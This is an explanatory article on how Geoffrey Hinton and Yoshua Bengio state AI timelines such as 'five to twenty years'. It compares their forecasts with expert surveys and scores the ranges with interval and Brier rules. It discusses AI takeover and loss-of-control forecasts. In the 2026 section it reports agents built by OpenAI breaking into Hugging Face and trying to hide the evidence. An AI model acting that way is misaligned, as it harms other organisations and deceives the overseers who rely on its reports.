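# Timeline Ranges in AI Risk Warnings: "Five to Twenty Years" and Its Effect on Credibility and Policy

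## Who gives these ranges, and what are they predicting?

Since 2023, several of the scientists who developed modern artificial intelligence have warned that it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. When journalists and lawmakers ask how soon, these scientists usually give a range rather than a single year. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most prominent of them, both said five to twenty years.

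A range as wide as five to twenty years appeals to scientists because it may protect a warning's credibility better than a single date would. A forecaster who named 2027 would have to answer for it on 1 January 2028, but one who said "five to twenty years" would not have to do so for a long time. The range may also weaken the push for policy, since a minister who hears it may reasonably fix on the twenty and turn to problems with nearer deadlines. A warning could therefore stay credible and still do little to prompt action. Both effects depend on what the numbers refer to, which is less clear than it sounds.

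### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton has worked on neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many small connections) since he was a graduate student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, when few researchers believed in the approach. In the 1980s he and his colleagues put forward backpropagation, the procedure engineers still use to train these networks. In 2012 he and two students built one that learned to recognise objects in photographs, and Google bought their small company the following year for $44 million (Fortune, 2023). Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* describes this career. Hinton split his time between Google and the University of Toronto until May 2023, when he resigned, he said, to discuss the dangers of AI without his words reflecting on the company. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics the next year.

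Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, stayed in academia. Time credits him with showing in 2003 that a neural network could learn the patterns of language by predicting the next word, and with helping to develop a technique called attention. Today's chatbots build on both. He, Hinton and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that he is, by some tallies, the most-cited living computer scientist. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on AI risks.

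Until 2023, Hinton thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and Bengio put human-level AI "decades to centuries away". Hinton described his earlier view in a New York Times interview, which DW quotes in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes how he changed his mind. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more. GPT-4, the next model, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, although he suspected that OpenAI had changed little in the basic design and had mainly added computing power and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on a training method of his own that might close the remaining gap.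 Together, these persuaded him that his old estimate was badly wrong. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton did not sign, because he saw no point in the United States stopping while China continued.

Their words on timing carry unusual weight for several reasons. They helped invent the methods in question, and revising their long-held views was uncomfortable because it cast doubt on the value of their life's work. Governments also listen to them. Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In November 2026 Hinton said he was about to pass on a warning to a group of government leaders, and Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, reported that Hinton would speak to an informal European Council summit on AI.

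There are reasons to discount that weight a little. Building neural networks is a different skill from forecasting, and by their own account both men had misjudged the pace of progress for years despite their expertise. Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", but they had watched the same products appear in the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent conclusions would be.

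Researchers can agree on when human-level AI will arrive and still disagree about whether it will be dangerous. In a statement for the US Senate, Bengio wrote that all three Turing winners, including LeCun, placed human-level AI between a few years and a few decades away. Yet LeCun told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he completely disagreed with the idea that machines would dominate people simply by being smarter.

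### Four things the number can refer to

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. Bengio's Senate statement refers to systems that equal or surpass human abilities in "most or all knowledge work", and AI could reach "most" many years before "all". Time applies both men's 2023 range to AI that outperforms humans at all tasks, which is a much more demanding standard.

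Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hinton and Bengio expect it to follow closely on human-level AI because of an advantage in hardware. People share knowledge through speech, at about 39 bits per second by Bengio's figure, while identical copies of a neural network can exchange trillions of learned values directly. A machine that learned only as well as a person would therefore soon know far more than any person. If they are right, one estimate can nearly cover the arrival of both human-level AI and superintelligence, and they sometimes use a single estimate that way.

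Other researchers distinguish more sharply between AGI and superintelligence. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, while 5.9% thought superintelligence did.

A loss of human control is a different kind of event, because it depends on AI systems' goals, the authority people give them and the safeguards in place, as well as on their capabilities. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who devised the method of training chatbots on human feedback, describes an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems, instead of humans, decide what happens on Earth (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque*, 2026). Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic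 AI Risks* that a system could do catastrophic harm without surpassing people at everything, so control might fail before superintelligence arrives, though it might also never fail.

For this reason, speakers tend to give a probability of a loss of control, or of the extinction that might follow, rather than a range of years in which to expect it. Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. Although he mentioned a decade, he thinks it far more likely than not that AI won't kill everyone in that time.

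Some warnings give the time left to act rather than a forecast of the technology. In an October 2026 interview summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton said that governments might have only one or two years to prepare rules and safety testing. This figure comes from subtracting the time needed to prepare from the time until dangerous AI arrives. For example, if dangerous AI is seven years off and a treaty needs five years to negotiate and bring into force, governments have two years to start. Bengio told Global News that society takes time to adapt, "whether it's legislation or international treaties".

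Suppose a scientist says "three years" in November 2026. If they mean human-level AI, a company could hand the work of its accountants and programmers to software by late 2029. If they mean superintelligence, software would far outclass the best human experts by then. If they mean a loss of control, people might no longer decide their own affairs. If they mean the time left to act, they are saying that safeguards must be in place by 2029, although the AI itself may come much later.

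In the middle of that month, the press used the number in several senses. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported a three-year warning about human control of AI from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where Christiano spoke. Amar Ujala (2026), a Hindi newspaper, reported Hinton's estimate that AI would become more intelligent than people in three to ten years. Sanganee's article ran under a headline that AI would kill us in three years. Yet in September Christiano had put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. In his lecture he gave roughly even odds of a takeover if the laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened.

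Some of the shortest ranges concern none of the four. *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023) estimates one to three years for direct threats to democracy and national security from people misusing AI, a forecast that does not involve human-level AI.

### Dates, ranges, intervals and medians

A builder asked when a kitchen will be finished can answer in several ways. "In six weeks" is a point date, and "four to ten weeks" is a range. If the builder adds that nine kitchens in ten take between four and ten weeks, the range becomes a 90% interval, and the customer knows that one job in ten falls outside it. Without that addition, nobody can tell how surprising it would be for the job to run past ten weeks.

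Suppose the median, the time by which half of such jobs are complete, is six weeks. That is earlier than the range's midpoint of seven weeks because kitchens often run very late and hardly ever finish very early. Technology forecasts can be lopsided in the same way, so a listener who turns "five to twenty years" into "about twelve" is using a number the forecaster never gave.

In 2023, Bengio gave five to twenty years for human-level AI "with 90% confidence". His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the same range for superhuman intelligence and calls it a 95% interval. The two claims can both be true, but giving the later milestone the same range with more confidence suggests a rounded judgement rather than a calculation. The Smithsonian account of Hinton's 2023 range includes no percentage, only the word "tentatively".

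Forecasters have good reason to give wide ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that particular abilities can appear abruptly even while overall performance improves steadily. For instance, language models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers do not yet know whether better methods will make such jumps predictable.

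### How the ranges compare with expert surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors from leading machine-learning venues since 2016. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the years by which respondents gave this an even chance of happening: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Respondents who estimated when machines could take over every occupation gave 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 estimate, and the researchers cannot fully explain the difference. The form of the question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a forecast of 29 years among people asked for a year and 46 among those asked for a probability.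 That 17-year difference is wider than the whole "five to twenty" range. The latest survey had 1,580 respondents from nearly 20,000 invitations, probably with too few from the leading AI companies, and it predates the advances of 2025 and 2026.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its standing expert panel in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the expert median for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave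 2047. News reports can easily leave out the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives an unconditional chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds year falls between those dates.

Five to twenty years from 2023 is 2028 to 2043. The most recent AI Impacts year falls just inside that window and the Institute's medians fall outside it, so Hinton and Bengio look early. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power are closer to their range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that the central estimates from these markets and models are in the 2030s. Differences of definition could account for much of the disagreement, since changing the definition shifts the estimates even within a single survey.

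More surprisingly, Bengio's forecast was rather confident, however vague it sounded to the people who heard it. He put 90% of his probability on a range of 15 years, while the Institute's experts spread just the middle half of theirs over 26 years, from 2039 to 2065. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends that anyone who summarises its results drop the median year and give two points instead, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that full automation becomes feasible, which are 55 years apart.

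## What have Hinton and Bengio said since 2023?

In 2023, Hinton gave the same range as Bengio, five to twenty years, but with much less confidence than Bengio's 90%. On 3 May, two days after the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google, a Twitter user reminded him that he had once expected AI to become smarter than a human in 30 to 50 years, and asked for his current estimate. "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence," he replied. He added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people, and that nobody really knew, "which is why we should worry now". *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the exchange.

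Hinton has answered the same question many times since then, and his answers differ more than they seem to. Twice, the press reported that his timeline had shortened when the range he gave, read literally, had become longer.

### 2023: one range, two levels of confidence

In a CBS interview in March 2023, which the LessWrong post transcribes, Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years, and that now "it may be 20 years or less". When the interviewer asked whether five years was a silly idea, Hinton said he wouldn't completely rule it out, though a few years earlier he would have. By May, five years was the lower end of his range.

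Hinton has given differing accounts of his earlier forecast. He told CBS it had been 20 to 50 years, and he told the New York Times 30 to 50 years "or even longer". According to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), a report of a talk he gave there, he had once thought that AI might take up to a century to become superintelligent. All three are recollections, so they show that he brought his forecast forward by decades but not by how many.

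In the same week as the Twitter reply, Hinton told the Guardian that he again put the range at five to 20 years, for what the reporter called "crunch time". He said he wouldn't rule out "a year or two", and still wouldn't rule out 100 years. He thought anyone who felt confident in this situation was "crazy". His range was therefore a best guess, and he didn't say how likely it was that the real date would fall outside it.

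He gave a reason for the long upper tail. Language models had by then been trained on nearly everything on the web, and he thought they might not get much further without access to people's private data, in which case progress could stall for a long time.

He also sometimes gave only the early end of his range. In another 2023 interview, with NPR, he said artificial general intelligence was "maybe only five years away", as Musto reported for Fox News. Someone who heard only that interview would have taken five years as his forecast, although it was the earliest point of the range he usually gave that year.

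After his Senate testimony in July 2023, Bengio published an essay on how he changed his mind. Immediately after giving the range of five to twenty years, he asks in a one-line paragraph, "And what if it was, indeed, just a few years?"

Bengio asked his readers to take seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive in under five years, though his own estimate made this unlikely. If the 10% outside his five-to-twenty-year range splits evenly between earlier and later dates, the chance is about one in twenty.

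Later in the essay he explains why, using an example from 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible at about 10% and thought the cautious course was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought the cautious course was to assume it would happen and take every precaution. Bengio concludes that scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but that decision-makers have to act while the question is still uncertain. The range of five to twenty years is his claim as a scientist, and "just a few years" is the case he wants decision-makers to prepare for. He also warns against claiming that doom is certain.

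The essay also gives a shorter timescale, which is easy to confuse with the first. Bengio wrote that catastrophic outcomes were possible "within a few years" through carelessness, malicious use or loss of control over highly autonomous systems.

### 2024: an even chance within twenty years

Hinton first gave a clear probability for a specific timeframe in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford on 19 February 2024. Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* quotes him as saying AI would get smarter than people "maybe in the next 20 years, I'd say with a probability of 0.5". He thought it would "probably" be much smarter within a hundred years. In June he repeated the estimate to BNN Bloomberg (2024), giving "a 50-50 chance" of AI becoming more intelligent than people in the next 20 years.

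This timeline is longer than the one he gave in 2023, although the magazine presented it as shorter. Twenty years was the late end of his 2023 range, and it was now his median.

Hinton's 2023 range for the arrival of smarter-than-human AI ran from 2028 to 2043. Nine months later, in February 2024, he gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2044. That 50% includes the chance of arrival before 2028, which he had refused to rule out, so the chance of arrival within his 2023 range must be below 50%. Bengio had given a 90% chance of arrival in the same fifteen years.

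These figures shouldn't be read as very precise. Hinton may have grown more cautious over the winter, or he may have used "5 to 20 years" loosely, without thinking of it as an interval. People also tend to say "a probability of 0.5" when they mean that they don't know. Either way, Hinton and Bengio gave the same range but held quite different beliefs.

Hinton generally expects superintelligence to follow closely on human-level AI. At Oxford he gave a horizon of twenty years for AI "smarter than us" and a hundred years for AI "much smarter than us". The two claims are compatible, since "within a hundred years" includes the year after human-level AI, but someone who expected a rapid jump wouldn't need the extra eighty years.

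That week he also told a Financial Times columnist that, if he were advising governments, he would say there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. If only an AI smarter than people could do this, dividing that 10% by his 50% chance of such an AI arriving in that time gives about a 20% chance of extinction within the period if it does arrive. This is an upper estimate of the risk he attributed to the smarter AI itself, because the interview also covered malicious people using AI, which doesn't require such a system.

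Yann LeCun, who thinks both men's fears are misplaced, also avoided naming a year. Analytics India Magazine reports that he estimated superintelligence was "years, if not decades" away, and that he has repeatedly put it decades away.

### 2025: "4 to 19 years"

CBS broadcast another interview with Hinton on 26 April 2025, two years after the first (CBS, 2025). PPC Land, a news site for the advertising trade, reported that he now expected superintelligence within "4 to 19 years" and called this a significant acceleration.

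The new range, four to nineteen years, is Hinton's original five to twenty with a year taken off each end, perhaps to account for the time that had passed. But he gave the original range in May 2023, so by 2025 he would have had to say three to eighteen to leave the forecast unchanged. If he meant the numbers exactly, his forecast had moved from 2028–2043 to 2029–2044, a year later at both ends.

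Hinton also said in the interview that there was "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less". A year earlier he had given even odds by 2044, so a good chance by 2035 is a much earlier forecast, even if "a good chance" means only 40%. He said AI had developed "even faster than I thought" and pointed to agents, which carry out tasks in the world as well as answering questions. He was also impressed by chain-of-thought reasoning. Earlier language models produced an answer one word at a time and stopped, whereas newer ones write out intermediate steps and use them to reach an answer. Researchers who favoured hand-written logic had long said that neural networks couldn't reason in this way, and Hinton said "they were just utterly wrong".

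The press also disagreed about what would arrive in ten years. PPC Land reported superintelligence, while Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reported artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI with humanlike cognitive abilities. Superintelligence is a much higher bar, so Fortune's version of the same sentence was a more modest forecast.

In August 2025, at the Ai4 industry conference, Hinton returned to his original numbers. CNN Business quoted him as saying of AGI, "A reasonable bet is sometime between five and 20 years." The quotation also appears in a blog's copy of the article, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025). Counted from August 2025, the range runs from 2030 to 2045, two years later at both ends than his 2023 range. This is a rolling range, meaning that the speaker repeats it in the same words years later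 and both ends move into the future.

Hinton's two 2025 ranges conflict if taken literally, because they put superintelligence (four to nineteen years) a year before AGI (five to twenty), the easier milestone. The simplest explanation is that neither range is accurate to a year and that the reporters chose the labels. Hinton has also described his risk estimates as rough. In the CBS interview, he called his 10 to 20% chance of AI taking control "just a wild guess". In an interview with Nicholas Thompson, reported in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20% and cautioned that "these numbers are all just gut feelings".

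In a BBC interview that Stellar Moments summarises, Hinton put superintelligence at roughly ten years away. He said that "quite a few reasonable experts" expected it in the next few years and that "almost all experts" expected it within 20. The surveys don't support the second claim, since the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional median was 2050 even for AGI, an easier milestone. Hinton may have been thinking of researchers he knows, many of whom work on the most advanced systems and expect faster progress, but the BBC's audience would have taken "almost all experts" to mean a consensus.

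### 2026: ten years, one year and eighteen months

At the Sana AI Summit in New York in late May 2026, Hinton gave forecasts for particular abilities, which are easier to check than a forecast of AI "smarter than us". He predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). He said matching Einstein would take longer, "maybe not in the next few years", but he expected to see things like that over the next 20.

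He chose mathematics because it is a closed system. A program can propose a conjecture, test it, learn from the failure and try another without new human data. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, improved in this way once it began learning from games it played against itself. Hinton thinks language models could do something similar with ordinary beliefs. If a model reasons from several of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, at least one of those beliefs or a step in the reasoning must be wrong, and engineers can use the contradiction to train the model without new text.

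This answers the doubt he raised in 2023, that models might run out of data. He now said they could get "hugely smarter without a lot more data". If he is right, one of his reasons for not ruling out 100 years is much weaker. The argument is stronger in mathematics than elsewhere, because a computer can check a proof. A contradiction between two beliefs about history or medicine shows that at least one is wrong, but not which.

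In September, Hinton briefed members of the US Congress behind closed doors. When someone asked how much time lawmakers had, he put it at about a year and little more, as NBC News reported on 17 September in a story relayed by NDTV Profit. He was estimating the time left to act, not predicting superintelligence by September 2027. By October he was allowing one or two years.

Hinton also described how predictions for superintelligence had shrunk. They used to be 30 or 50 years, he said, then came down to 10 or 20, and now "a lot of the researchers are saying only a few years". The first figure matches his own old estimate, and the second is close to his later range of five to twenty years. He attributed the third to other people. He didn't say that his own estimate had fallen to "a few" years, though a listener could easily think so.

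Two developments prompted the urgency. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the evidence. Hinton called this a "little Chernobyl". He also told reporters that AI was now "designing better AI", which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Each generation of AI can then help build the next one faster, so a forecast that assumes steady progress will give too late a date.

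Hinton's next well-known statement came on Wednesday 11 November, two days after Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and two days before Hinton addressed EU leaders at an AI summit in Dublin. According to a ZeroHedge article reposted by Freedom Bunker, Hinton said he had been scaring people by telling them that AI would get smarter than them and that "it might happen within 10 years". Then he went to Christiano's lectures and heard that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", which he found "terrifying". He said he would tell the government leaders about it on Friday.

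Hinton's ten years referred to AI becoming smarter than people, while Christiano was talking about an AI takeover. In his lecture, Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. The eighteen-month figure comes from Hinton's retelling. NTV's Turkish report *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) attributed the three years to Christiano and the ten to Hinton. Amar Ujala credited Hinton with three to ten years and may have merged the two men's figures.

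Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, citing the Telegraph, reports Hinton as saying that people will not control a superintelligent AI and that it will control them. On that view, a takeover follows almost directly from superintelligence, which gave Hinton a reason to treat forecasts of the two as nearly the same.

It is less clear whether Christiano changed Hinton's own estimate, since calling a forecast terrifying doesn't mean agreeing with it. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian report that draws on the Daily Mail, quotes Hinton as saying that the moment when machines surpass human intelligence is now "very near". It adds that Christiano's forecasts led him to consider a much earlier date than the decade he had assumed. He gave no new number. In Dublin he warned, without giving a date, that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI,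 according to Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*.

### The statements side by side

| Date | Speaker | Words | Event | Stated confidence | Where he said it, and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Hinton | "it may be 20 years or less" | "General purpose AI" | "May" | CBS, in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* |
| 3 May 2023 | Hinton | "5 to 20 years" | AI smarter than a human | "Without much confidence" | Twitter, in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* |
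| May 2023 | Hinton | "I wouldn't rule out a year or two" | "Crunch time" (the reporter's phrase) | "Huge uncertainty" | The Guardian, in Technology Times |
| 2023 | Hinton | "Maybe only five years away from that" | AGI | "Maybe" | NPR, in Musto |
| 2023 | Bengio | "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence" | Human-level AI | 90% | His own essay, Bengio |
| 19 February 2024 | Hinton | "in the next 20 years, I'd say with a probability of 0.5" | AI smarter than people | 50% | Romanes Lecture, in Analytics India Magazine |
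| June 2024 | Hinton | "a 50-50 chance" in 20 years | AI more intelligent than people | 50% | BNN Bloomberg |
| April 2025 | Hinton | "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less" | Superintelligence | "A good chance" | CBS, in PPC Land |
| August 2025 | Hinton | "sometime between five and 20 years" | AGI | "A reasonable bet" | Ai4 conference; CNN Business, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* |
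| May 2026 | Hinton | "if you think about the next 20 years" | AI on a level with Einstein | "I think" | Sana AI Summit, in Lichtenberg |
| September 2026 | Hinton | "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" | Time left to act | "Maybe" | US Capitol; NBC News, in NDTV Profit |
| 11 November 2026 | Hinton | "It might happen within 10 years" | AI smarter than people | "Might" | Freedom Bunker |

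### What changed

Hinton's later estimates dropped the lower end of his range. "Five to twenty years" gives an earliest time, but "10 years or less" and "within 10 years" don't. Smarter-than-human AI arriving in 2024 would have fallen outside the range he gave on Twitter, whereas an arrival in 2027 would fit what he said in November 2026. The upper end fell by less than the change from twenty years to ten suggests, because twenty was the outer limit of his range, while ten, which he qualified with "a good chance" or "might", was closer to a median.

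The end date implied by Hinton's ten-year estimate has also started to move later, from 2035 in April 2025 to 2036 in November 2026. Between those statements, he saw AI agents break into another company's systems and concluded that AI was now designing better AI. He kept his own estimate at ten years, and the shorter ones he mentioned came from other researchers.

Hinton's confidence became harder to judge. In 2023 he warned his audience not to rely on his numbers, and in 2024 he gave a plain 50%. "A good chance" is vaguer, and "might" commits him to very little, since someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 could also say it might come within ten years. Bengio's 90% remains the firmest of these statements, and the only one that gives a probability for a range with both a lower and an upper limit.

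The event Hinton predicts has changed less than the headlines suggest. He nearly always says some version of "smarter than us", which journalists reported as AGI or superintelligence. The real change came in 2026, when he began to answer a different question, about how long governments had left.

Hinton's estimates of catastrophe show a similar shift. In February 2024 he gave a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in 20 years. In September 2026 he thought 10% within a decade was not unreasonable. If the risk were the same every year, the first estimate would be about 0.5% a year and the second about 1%. Lichtenberg gives Hinton's view as 10 to 20% within 30 years, or between 0.4% and 0.7% a year. Hinton surely doesn't think the risk is constant, because it depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. The calculation shows only that his percentages mean little without their time periods.

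The short deadlines seem inconsistent with the ten-year estimate. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in ten years, a one-year deadline would make sense only if the safeguards took nine years to prepare. Hinton more likely based the deadline on the forecasts of researchers who expect superintelligence in a few years, because the consequences of being late would be so severe. Bengio reasoned the same way in 2023, when he gave a range starting at five years and then asked what would happen if superintelligence was only a few years away.

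## What would prove "five to twenty years" wrong?

Bengio's 2023 forecast is the easiest to check of all the statements on timing that he and Hinton have made, because he gave it a probability of 90%. He published it in August 2023, so his range of five to twenty years runs from August 2028 to August 2043. If the other 10% is split evenly, there is a 5% chance that human-level AI arrives before August 2028 and a 5% chance that it arrives after August 2043 or never.

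Bengio's forecast will have failed if human-level AI has not arrived by 2043, but it could fail much sooner if human-level AI arrives before the range begins. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. If it does, human-level AI will have arrived by then too, at least seven months before the earliest date in Bengio's range.

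### How surprising would an early arrival be?

Bengio gave two end points and a percentage, and many curves fit those. A lognormal curve is a convenient illustration, though he never endorsed it. It is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the time by the same factor, so it allows no negative times and has a long tail of late dates. It suits this range because ten is twice five and twenty is twice ten, which puts the median at ten years.

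The 90% determines the curve's spread, sigma. A bell curve has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so sigma is ln(2)/1.645, or about 0.42. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then Φ(ln(*t*/10)/0.42), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point.

By the start of December 2026, 3.3 years had passed, and the formula gives about a 0.4% chance of arrival by then. The chance rises to about 2.6% by the end of 2027 and about 24% by the end of 2030. Someone who held these beliefs would be astonished by an arrival in 2026 and very surprised by one in 2027.

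The small figures depend on the shape of the curve. Bengio gave only a total of about 5% before August 2028. Spreading that evenly over the five years gives a 3.3% chance by December 2026, eight times the lognormal figure, and a 4.4% chance by the end of 2027. Under either curve, he thought in 2023 that an arrival in 2027 was unlikely.

An arrival outside that range wouldn't prove that he had reasoned badly. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sees one event in ten fall outside their 90% intervals. Statisticians test calibration by checking many forecasts against what happened, but human-level AI will arrive at most once, and neither man has published many forecasts of this kind.

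A single arrival can still help a listener choose between two forecasters. Suppose a colleague of Bengio's had said "three to five years" in 2023, also with 90% confidence. The illustrative curve gives an arrival in that window just under a 5% chance, so it would be about 19 times as likely under the colleague's forecast. If it happened, a listener who had trusted the two equally should be about 95% confident that the colleague had the better forecast.

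### Scoring a range

Statisticians can also score a range once they know the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery describe one method, the interval score, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2005 technical report that became a journal article in 2007. The forecaster always gets one penalty point for each year of the range's width. If the event falls outside the range, each year of the miss adds 2/α points, where α is the probability left outside the range. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each year of the miss adds 20 points.

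For a range from *l* to *u* and an arrival at *x*, the score is:

- *u* − *l*, if *x* falls inside the range
- (*u* − *l*) + (2/α)(*l* − *x*), if *x* comes before *l*
- (*u* − *l*) + (2/α)(*x* − *u*), if *x* comes after *u*

Lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery add a minus sign so that higher is better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work uses the opposite convention.

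Here is how Bengio's range and the colleague's would do with three different arrival times.

| Human-level AI arrives after | "Five to twenty years", 90% | "Three to five years", 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 15 + 20 × 1 = 35 | 2 |
| 10 years | 15 | 2 + 20 × 5 = 102 |
| 25 years | 15 + 20 × 5 = 115 | 2 + 20 × 20 = 402 |

The colleague's range scores much better than Bengio's if AI arrives in 2027. The two ranges tie if it arrives at about five years and eight months, in the spring of 2029, and Bengio's scores better for any later arrival.

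The scoring rule also discourages a forecaster from padding a range to be safe. Suppose Bengio considered moving his upper end from twenty years to twenty-one. The extra year would add one penalty point for certain and remove up to 20 if AI arrived after year twenty, so it is worth adding only if he thinks the chance of that is more than one in twenty. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so he does best by setting each end where he thinks there is a 5% chance that AI arrives beyond it. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when nobody can expect to gain by reporting something they don't believe. Someone who believed the illustrative curve would expect a penalty of about 20 with "five to twenty years" and about 121 with "three to five".

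Narrower ranges can score worse than wider ones even when they contain the outcome equally often. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods, whose ranges all contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges averaged 3.79 units wide, against 4.00 for the standard method, but its score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55. Its ranges shrank almost to a point when the outcome was hardest to predict, so its misses could be large.

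Another of their measures, the continuous ranked probability score, can compare a range directly with a single date. It measures the error of the forecaster's whole curve in years, and for a single date it equals the number of years by which the date was wrong. Suppose a third forecaster had said "ten years". If AI arrives after four years, the date is wrong by 6 and the illustrative curve scores 4.4. If it arrives after twenty-five, the date is wrong by 15 and the curve scores 11.6. The date does better only if AI arrives within about a year of August 2033. A scientist as uncertain as Bengio therefore does better on accuracy with a range than with a date, whether or not audiences reward the range.

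### Ranges that nobody can score

An interval score can't be calculated for a range without a stated confidence level (1 − α). If human-level AI arrived after four years, "five to twenty years" would score 19 as a 50% interval, 35 as a 90% interval and 55 as a 95% interval. Hinton gave the range in May 2023 "without much confidence", which could mean 50% or lower, so his forecast has no definite score.

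He also told the Guardian that he wouldn't rule out a year or two, or a hundred years, so no arrival between those dates could contradict him. If he had called "one to a hundred years" a 90% interval, it would have scored 99 whenever AI arrived in that span, which is worse than Bengio's range scores for any arrival in the first 24 of those years. Because he gave no percentage, even that penalty doesn't apply.

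Hinton said plainly that he didn't know, so he wasn't dodging the question, but his uncertainty often didn't reach the public. In *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk*, Romero (2023) complained that journalists and readers had overlooked how unsure Hinton was: "He's not worried because he knows, but because he doesn't know." That uncertainty also limits the credit Hinton can claim. If human-level AI arrives in 2031, he can say only that he hadn't ruled it out, while Bengio can point to a forecast that gave it good odds.

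A forecast can be checked without a range. In September 2026 Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, as La Nouvelle Tribune reported, so anyone can check the forecast in September 2029. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Christiano's forecast would score 0.02 if no such loss happens and 0.72 if one does. Three years without one would be very weak evidence against his forecast, because he gave that outcome an 85% chance. It would be somewhat stronger evidence against a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25 either way.

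### When the range moves

A rolling range creates a different problem. If somebody had asked Bengio again in August 2026, and he had learned only that human-level AI had not yet arrived, his "five to twenty years" should have become about "two to seventeen", because three years had passed. The illustrative curve gave human-level AI only a 0.2% chance of arriving in those three years, so ruling them out hardly shifts the two end dates.

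Repeating "five to twenty" in August 2026 would move the range to 2031–2046. That might be justified if progress had been slower than expected. Hinton repeated the range in August 2025, a few months after telling CBS that AI was developing even faster than he had thought. That evidence should have brought both ends of the range closer to the present.

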